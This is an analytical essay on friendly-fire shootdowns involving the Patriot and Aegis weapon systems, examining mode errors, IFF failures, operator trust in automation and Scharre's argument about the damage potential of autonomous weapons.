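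Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are harder to identify. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that its automatic logic handled unusual or ambiguous situations too unreliably to be used against aircraft. It also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, short of stopping it. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

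In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Engineers had upgraded the system to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which come in too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in the system. Some of that confidence rested on disputed figures. The military and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but congressional auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

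The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. It engaged both allied aircraft because it had classified them as missiles.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

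The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

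The criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought they should have reflected only the threat from Iraq.

A reply to the IFF query would have prevented the classification. The battery's equipment for the encrypted code was working, and the Tornado's had passed a check on the ground. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. They thought its IFF had probably lost power, a failure the cockpit might not display. The crew could use the procedures for returning without a working IFF only if they knew it had failed.

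All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor, although an IFF set without power might not have responded to it either.

The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry describes it as operating "autonomously", which here means that it was cut off from the wider air picture, not that the missile launched automatically.

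The crew checked the computer's classification with an IFF query, but a second failure to reply added almost no information because the computer had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track. The officers of the Royal Majesty made a similar mistake when they compared a chart and a map that both depended on the same GPS receiver. A better check of Patriot's classification would have used other information, such as the air picture at headquarters or a change in the track's path. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it turned or descended.

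It isn't clear how long the crew could have waited before deciding. The British inquiry puts the time at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the system's development, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. A minute would have given the crew time to question the symbol rather than simply accept or reject it, which is about all they could do in ten seconds.

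The Tornado case is mainly one of misplaced trust. When the Patriot crew fired, the system did what they expected, but they were wrong about what the symbol represented. They had learned this trust from the Army, which, according to the Ministry of Defence, trained crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". US investigators blamed the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

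### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before anything fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Patriot would go on tracking and classifying, but it couldn't launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Its response to a track classified as a ballistic missile now depended on two settings:

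| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Waits for an operator to authorise firing |
| Automatic | No launch | Fires unless an operator stops it |

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, south-west of Baghdad. According to Hawley, the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The table is based on Hawley's account, and its last column is partly a reconstruction.

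| Event | State of the battery | What the tactical director believed |
|---|---|---|
| False missile track appears | Automatic, launchers on standby | A missile is coming, and nothing can fire yet |
| Director orders launchers to ready | Automatic, launchers ready | The battery is preparing to fire |
| First available launcher fires | Automatic, interceptors in flight | Firing still needs a further order |
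| An interceptor hits the F/A-18 | Target apparently destroyed | The battery has stopped a missile |

The interceptor was a newer type that has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. It flew towards where the missile should have been, and its seeker found White's aircraft.

This is a classic mode error. In semi-automatic mode, the battery would have waited for authorisation, as the director intended, but in automatic mode the order to make the launchers ready was in effect an order to fire. Hawley says the director either didn't know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what making the launchers ready would do. As aboard the John S. McCain, the person giving the order wasn't at the controls that determined its effect.

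The standby safeguard prevented accidental launches, but it also turned a routine preparation into the last human decision before firing. Rushby had found the same pattern in the MD-88 autopilot, where fixing one automation surprise produced another.

### What remains uncertain about the F/A-18

Hawley's account makes sense of the director's order, but a summary of the official investigation, quoted by NBC News Clone, allows another interpretation. According to the summary, the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile", ordered the battery to launch status and violated procedures in doing so. If the director meant to fire, there was no mode error, and this was another case of trust in a false classification. Hawley's version is probably the better guide to what the director intended, because it is more detailed and his team had read documents from the Army's inquiries.

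Investigators had little data to settle the matter. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Riggs, a television journalist, had travelled with the battery that fired but left before the shootdown, and relied on unnamed sources for the event itself.

The origin of the false track is also uncertain. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed that two similar radars following the same aircraft could produce a false missile track. Investigators concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). These accounts are compatible if the false track came from radar signals reflected off the aircraft.

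Riggs's report also suggests that not all Patriot crews trusted the system blindly. In Kuwait before the war, he saw soldiers deal with repeated false missile tracks. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had already encountered similar trouble, but nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. Raytheon's training system couldn't reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practise recognising them.

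The soldiers therefore knew that the radar could be wrong. But Riggs's sources said the track on 2 April did not look like any of the earlier false ones. Several batteries seemed to be tracking it, and the computer showed it coming from Iraq and landing on the battery's own position. The operators could have checked the data to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before they did.

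About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the symbol for White's companion aircraft change to a missile. Its officers had been ordered to launch, but they had more time than the battery near Karbala, and they examined the flight data first and held their fire. This is the best evidence that the second look could have worked. If the tactical director's order had only prepared the launchers, the battery near Karbala might have made the same check in the seconds it had left.

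An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight bias. Navy officials told White's father that White saw the interceptors launch and tried to evade them, but that they reached him in under ten seconds. To abort them in that time, someone would have had to realise that the launch was unintended or the target was false, while every screen showed a successful defence.

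### Hawley's diagnosis

When the Army asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 to explain the shootdowns, his team traced them to decisions made years earlier. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, much as Bainbridge had described in 1983. Nobody had established what the remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley reports that this information didn't reach the training courses.

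As upgrades accumulated, the crew's job shifted from controlling engagements to supervising them. The Army still taught the job as a set of drills and often gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. When the general who had requested the study asked how anyone could stay alert through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic", Hawley answered that people can't do so reliably.

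His best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. The crew's authority to stop an engagement makes no difference if they do not know enough to tell a bad engagement from a good one. Officials could still say the weapon was under human control, because putting "a warm body" at the console was enough to meet that requirement.

Hawley had given a similar warning in 1992. After reading the research on automation, he wrote a paper concluding that using Patriot in automatic mode would lead to trouble. The Army's developers weren't persuaded. He writes that after the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

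Outsiders can't easily check the warning, because the 1992 version was unpublished. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published the paper in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), only after the laboratory had begun studying the shootdowns. Hawley also claims less for such predictions than the specialist did. He says human-factors researchers are good at predicting what kinds of error a design will cause, but very poor at predicting how many or when.

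*Machine Failing* places more of the blame on procurement, as it does for the John S. McCain collision. Soldiers tried Raytheon's system only when the design was nearly complete. The work also reports Hawley's account of an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. This explanation mostly extends Hawley's, since he also criticised the process.

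### Forty-one thousand sorties and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight of the engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth was a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

The board also identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents, which included a US F-16 pilot firing on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. First, the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air defence systems shared too little information, which left a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly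 aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. With that ratio, even a very accurate classifier will produce many false alarms. Suppose Patriot had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile:

- Real missiles: 9
- Friendly aircraft displayed as missiles: 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41
- Share of missile symbols that are friendly aircraft: 41 ÷ 50 = 82 per cent

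In a nuclear attack with 1,000 incoming missiles and ten friendly aircraft, the same error rate would probably produce no false alarms. Even with identical software, the reliability of a symbol depends on the mix of objects in the sky.

The actual record also looks much better per sortie than per engagement. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500, but US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. The only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

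The board wanted operators to have more control over engagements. According to Hawley, the board also recommended in its classified report that training include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

### What the Army changed, and what kept happening

Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the airspace, barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask first. The restriction prevented further friendly fire largely by taking Patriot out of the war, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

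Some units continued to use standby to prevent automatic launches until the Army added a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This is a better fix than standby because it separates preparing to fire from consenting to fire, so an officer can order a battery to get ready without risking a launch.

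The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought perhaps the most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong. But training didn't become much longer, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts.

In 2006 the Army tested new software intended to correct many of the problems of 2003. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017 he wrote that such incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

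*Patriot*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) on a test that ended in January 2013, also found that training didn't prepare operators for complex engagements. The two previous tests had found the same problem. The Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators before the 2013 test, so this crew may have performed worse than a typical one. Neither source gives the number of friendly aircraft the crews engaged, so the tests show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

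### When there is no time to ask

Hawley isn't opposed to automatic engagement. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who have to approve each shot may be overwhelmed. He also warns that crews can trust a system too little. Riggs describes a possible example from the day after White's death, when the same battery's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with headquarters and was authorized to fire, but no longer trusted the system enough to do so. Sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case the crew's distrust prevented another friendly-fire shootdown. If they had been real missiles, it would have left the battery undefended.

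Attacks on this scale have since happened. A Ukrainian brigade commander said in Babel's *The commander of the anti-aircraft brigade told how on May 16 Patriot* that 16 ballistic targets approached from different directions almost simultaneously on 16 May 2023, most of them aimed at the Patriot system. Iraq fired about 23 ballistic missiles during the entire 2003 invasion, according to Modern War Institute's *Hypersonic Hype*. A single operator who took ten seconds to approve each engagement in the 2023 attack would have needed 160 seconds for all 16 targets.

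In hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*, a Ukrainian operator says his team has at most ten seconds between receiving a warning and being ready to engage. In that time they turn on the radar, switch it to search for ballistic missiles and find the target. *One missile per target* (Konyk, 2026), citing Ukraine's western air command, reports that another commander said his unit tries to use as few interceptors as possible. People still make important choices about how Patriot fights, but they can make many of them before an attack begins. Neither account specifies whether the crews used automatic mode, so they are evidence of the need for speed, not of how well people supervise the system.

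The choice of mode becomes harder when missiles and friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. In August 2024 Ukraine was investigating whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s, according to a headline in DefenseMirror's *Kuwaiti Air Defense Shoots Down Three U.S. F-15E Jets in "Friendly Fire"* (2026). The war the United States began against Iran in February 2026 has put more crews in this position. US Army air defenders face the largest air and missile defence fight in the country's history, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses*.

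In that war, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack on 2 March 2026 local time, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). A Patriot had destroyed the Tornado in Kuwait in 2003, but this probably wasn't a repeat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing sources, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was believed responsible. If so, one or more pilots shot down more friendly aircraft in one morning than Patriot did in the whole 2003 invasion. Taking automation out of the firing decision wouldn't by itself prevent friendly fire.

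## Two warships with the Aegis combat system: Vincennes and Gettysburg

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and it does much the same job at sea as Patriot does on land. Its main radar, the SPY-1, follows many aircraft and missiles at once. Its computers give each track a number, send it IFF queries, add reports from other ships and aircraft, and control the ship's missiles. In the combat information centre, operators watch individual consoles, while the captain and senior officers also have large shared screens. An operator selects a track on a console to see its height and speed. Aegis doesn't identify types of aircraft, so the crew have to. In both cases below, a person also decided to fire, so the human was in the loop.

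### What the Vincennes recorded and what its crew reported

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with tapes that recorded what Aegis had tracked and which buttons the operators had pressed. Times are local, and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

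| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away | Unknown, assumed hostile |
| 10:20 | 6,160 ft at 34 miles; an ordinary IFF code that any aircraft may use | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 7,000 ft at 29 miles | Ship reports an Iranian F-14; one officer says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft |
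| 10:22 | 9,200 ft at 22 miles | Two operators recall the height starting to fall |
| 10:23 | 11,230 ft at 16 miles, 371 knots | Soon afterwards, reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12,400 ft at 12 miles, 380 knots | Captain turns the firing key; operators recall heights of 6,000 to 8,000 ft |
| 10:24:43 | First missile hits at 13,500 ft | Ship later reports an F-14 descending through 7,800 ft at 445 knots |

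The airliner climbed throughout, inside its assigned air corridor. The captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He raised his hand to acknowledge the "possible COMAIR" remark.

### The reassigned track number

The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, joined the data network and used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away.

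According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines this confusion between the two aircraft as an explanation for the belief that the airliner was descending.

If this is right, the track number worked much like a mode. At 10:17 a question about 4474 would have been about the airliner, but five minutes later the same question was about a different aircraft, though nobody on the Vincennes had ordered the change.

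The tapes give the explanation some support. At 10:22 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship's later report gave a speed of 445 knots, but the airliner's recorded speeds didn't exceed 385 knots. Two operators also remembered the height starting to fall at about this time.

Fogarty found that no track crossover had occurred, but he meant only that two aircraft had not shared the number 4131. An officer could still have asked about the old number, so the finding does not contradict the explanation.

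The reassigned number can't explain the last reports, which began at about 15 miles, because Aegis had already dropped 4474 from its records. The officers also heard these reports from the tactical information coordinator, an operator who remembered that the number had changed. He recalled calling out heights together with ranges of 11 miles or less, and he couldn't have read those ranges from an aircraft 110 miles away. The mix-up may have started the belief that the airliner was descending, but something else sustained it.

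### A misreading under stress

The coordinator's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty consulted Navy medical specialists, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they expect. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. He used every gap on the voice circuit to warn the officers, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

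Fogarty also considered simpler mistakes. The coordinator might have confused the range and height on his screen. He might also have called out only the range, which really was falling, and his listeners might have taken it for height.

It was difficult to check information aboard the ship. One of its two main guns had jammed, so the crew turned sharply at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The captain's air-defence adviser could still have checked the aircraft's height on the console in front of him. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

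When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed rather than Aegis. Fogarty's report partly supports that reading, concluding that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

### An automation surprise before the misreading

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 before anyone reported a descent, and that belief probably came from a misunderstanding of the equipment. As the airliner took off, the operator responsible for identification selected it on his console and directed his IFF queries at the area around Bandar Abbas. The selection followed the airliner, but the query area stayed in place unless he moved it by hand. For almost 90 seconds, he had the airliner selected but was reading replies from around the airfield.

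Fogarty thought that the reply had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground there, and that atmospheric conditions had carried its signal unusually far. The crew associated its code with Iranian F-14s. The operator naturally assumed that the reply came from the aircraft he had selected. If this reconstruction is correct, the false identification was an automation surprise, because the equipment worked as designed but not as its operator assumed. De Boer and Dekker's narrower definition would exclude it, since nobody noticed any strange behaviour.

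The displays made the mistake harder to catch. An operator labeled the track "F-14" on a large screen, but the large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so the officers saw the mistaken label without the readings that counted against it. To find out whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to select it on a console and compare successive altitude readings.

The crew also experienced an automation surprise that they noticed. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles, but Aegis did not assign one because another officer hadn't given authorisation. That officer, who was inexperienced and had qualified only through on-the-job training, kept pressing "engage" and getting the message "SELECT WEAPON". He found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. This confusion cannot have caused the shootdown, since it could only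 have delayed the launch.

The F-14 identification was probably an automation surprise, while the final reports that the aircraft was descending were mainly a human misreading that the displays did little to correct. Two senior officers disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have settled the decision to fire, because the aircraft was still unidentified, approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

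The remedies reflected both readings. Fogarty recommended making the IFF query area follow the selected track and letting crews show altitude on the large screens. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider a display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

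The captain of another ship, the Sides, saw the aircraft climbing, detected no fighter radar and correctly judged that it wasn't a threat. According to Naval History and Heritage Command, he didn't pass on his assessment because he assumed that the Vincennes, which had Aegis, had better information. His trust in the system was justified, but the officers on the Vincennes were relying on their colleagues' reports of what it showed.

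### What wasn't working on the Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile hit the first jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The other narrowly missed the second jet. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after US strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group.

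Its version of Aegis was one of the most modern in service, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. But several of the functions that should have identified the jets were faulty or limited that night:

| Function | Condition |
|---|---|
| IFF | Frequent intermittent faults, including out-of-date information and a failure to display replies in one of its modes |
| Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share positions and other data | Degraded for weeks; down from about 6 pm to just after 9 pm, roughly two hours before the shootdown |
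| The ship's SPY-1 radar | Crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, until shortly before the launches |
| Radar on the E-2D early-warning aircraft overhead | Had problems of its own |

The information about IFF and Link 16 comes from the Navy's investigation. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quote the investigation at length. Only the reduction in radar coverage was deliberate.

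Many of the crew knew that the IFF system was unreliable, and several told investigators about its frequent faults. But the crew hadn't properly reported the faults up the chain of command, and the strike group had done little about them. The people on watch during the shootdown didn't know that IFF wasn't working. The watch was changing at about the time the jets were returning, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

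### How "unknown" became "missile"

The displays showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles, partly because they believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The Gettysburg hadn't taken part in planning the strikes, and its watch team didn't understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The captain had also been surprised when commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships.

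The investigation blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Some invented numbers show why that belief mattered so much. Suppose that a working IFF system gets a reply from 19 out of 20 friendly jets and never from a missile, and that a crew initially consider a jet and a missile equally likely:

- If IFF is working and there is no reply, the chance of a missile rises from 50 to about 95 per cent, because a missile is 20 times as likely as a jet not to reply.
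- If IFF isn't working, neither would reply, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

The crew would see "unknown" either way. They could interpret it correctly only if they also knew the condition of the equipment.

This fits the definition of an automation surprise, since the system failed to identify friendly aircraft when its operators expected it to. The system was also malfunctioning, unlike the Vincennes's IFF equipment. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved software and affected ships across the fleet.

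### The second missile

The second Super Hornet had just refuelled from the first. Its crew saw the first missile explode, then the Gettysburg launch another, which turned towards them. The pilot accelerated, and the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it.

Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 pm Greenwich time. The second jet was also marked "unknown", so the reasoning behind the first launch applied to it too. The explosion probably didn't make the crew doubt that reasoning, because intercepting a missile would also have caused an explosion.

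People elsewhere in the strike group had better information. At 11:25 a military lawyer on the staff saw the markings of friendly aircraft on what the group had identified as a missile. Then someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. But the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that aboard the Gettysburg, calls to cease fire were ignored or went unheard. The launches were about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second.

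### What the Navy concluded

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. Forceful backup means that subordinates speak up firmly when they think something is wrong. The summary doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Navy's public account focused more on human failings than on equipment, as it did after the John S. McCain collision.

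There is good evidence for the training problem. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration".

Investigators criticised the captain most severely, calling the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That criticism is only partly fair, because many of those on watch did not know the technology was failing. The investigators found, however, that the captain was able to understand and reduce the problems with both the equipment and the crew's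 proficiency.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but this is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF malfunction or with the Navy's spending.

### Right data and missing data

| | Vincennes | Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|
| State of the system | Working; it recorded the correct height and IFF code | IFF faulty, Link 16 unreliable, radar coverage recently reduced |
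| Crew's belief | An F-14 was descending towards the ship | IFF and Link 16 were working, friendly aircraft had landed, and the unknown tracks were missiles |
| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain learned of the possible threat | Enough to prevent the shootdown, according to the investigation |

The Vincennes's officers would probably have done better to trust their consoles over their colleagues, while the Gettysburg's should have trusted their displays less. Crews need to know how far to trust a particular reading at a particular moment. Teaching them to be more sceptical in general, as the Army did after the Patriot shootdowns, could have helped on the Gettysburg but made things worse on the Vincennes.

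More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check. On the Vincennes, reading the height twice on a console would have taken seconds, but nobody in the chain from the coordinator to the captain did it. On the Gettysburg, Task & Purpose quotes the finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". But the watch team had no reason to question an "unknown" label while they thought IFF was working. They would have had a reason if the display had shown whether an aircraft hadn't replied or the ship couldn't query it properly.

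## Would autonomous weapons make surprises worse?

People decided to fire in both Aegis shootdowns, and on the Vincennes they got the aircraft's height wrong while the computer had it right. That might seem a reason to leave more of the decision to the machine. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues for caution on grounds of safety alone. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, set aside law and ethics and assumed that an autonomous weapon would do its job properly under most conditions. His argument runs roughly like this:

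1. If nobody can supervise a machine while it works, people can control it only by predicting what it will do and using it where it will behave acceptably.
2. The more complex the machine and its surroundings, the harder it is to know under which conditions it will fail.
3. Over a long enough period of use, some failures will therefore take its operators by surprise.
4. A failing machine does more damage the longer it takes someone to correct it, and that takes longest when nobody can intervene.
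5. An autonomous weapon can therefore do more damage when it fails than an equivalent semi-autonomous one, which needs a person's approval for each target.

Scharre's conclusion is about how bad the failures of autonomous weapons would be. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, and he rejects the common claim that such weapons are simply unpredictable. They may behave well almost all the time. But they are brittle, meaning they tend to fail badly in situations their designers didn't plan for, and nobody can test every situation in advance.

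He gives some reasons to believe this. According to a programming handbook he cites, rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has roughly 20 million lines, which at that rate would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. New surroundings can also expose problems that testing missed. The onboard computers on eight F-22 fighters failed as the planes crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing hadn't revealed what the software would do there.

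Scharre counts any departure from what a system's operator intended as a failure. This is a little broader than an automation surprise, which depends on what the operator expected. If a commander knows that a weapon picks the wrong vehicle once in 50 attacks, an attack on the wrong vehicle is unintended but shouldn't be a surprise.

### Damage potential

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing system could do before a person is able to correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on the size of its warhead, the kind of target, the number of shots, how fast and how far away it can attack, and how long it takes someone to stop it.

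He compares two anti-radar weapons. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a pilot has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a drone that dives into radars, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in recognising friendly radars, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one. Its operators also choose an area rather than a particular radar, so they can't consider whether the radar it finds is near homes.

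Each of these weapons can hit only one target. Scharre also imagines a reusable drone that hunts radars with several missiles. He doesn't give a formula for its damage potential, but a simple version is:

wrong strikes = n × min(m, k)

Here n is the number of drones with the same flaw, m is the number of missiles each one carries, and k is the number each could fire before someone stopped it. In a hypothetical example, a drone carries six missiles and can fire one every five minutes. A flaw makes it mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, and plenty of friendly radars are within range.

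| Control arrangement | Before someone stops the drone | One drone | 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target | Operator approves one wrong target, sees the result and refuses the next (k = 1) | 1 | Up to 40 |
| A person monitors and can intervene | Operator needs 12 minutes to recognise the problem and stop it, so the drone fires at 0, 5 and 10 minutes (k = 3) | 3 | 120 |
| Nobody can intervene | Drone fires everything it has (k is at least 6) | 6 | 240 |

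How much monitoring helps depends on how fast the weapon can fire. If the drone could fire every ten seconds, it would use up its missiles in under a minute, and an operator who needed 12 minutes to intervene would be too late. Scharre compares this to giving a steering wheel to an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at motorway speed.

The 40 drones whose targets need approval could make as many as 40 wrong strikes, but only if all 40 operators approved the same mistake. Scharre thinks that is extremely unlikely, because people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, while identical software will repeat its error. If only one operator in four approved, there would be ten wrong strikes. But people with the same training and displays aren't fully independent. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, so many of them might have approved the same false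 target.

### Air France 447

Scharre's main example from aviation is Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. In his account, the airspeed sensors froze about four hours into the flight and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. They recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots then made a series of errors that stalled it, and they kept misreading what it was doing until it was too late. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automated processes that the pilots couldn't follow, some of which were still running while they flew by hand.

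The crash is good evidence that a complex machine can confuse trained people just when they need to understand it. Scharre also cites it as a case of people trusting automation too little and intervening unnecessarily, but by his own description the autopilot had switched itself off, so the pilots had to take over.

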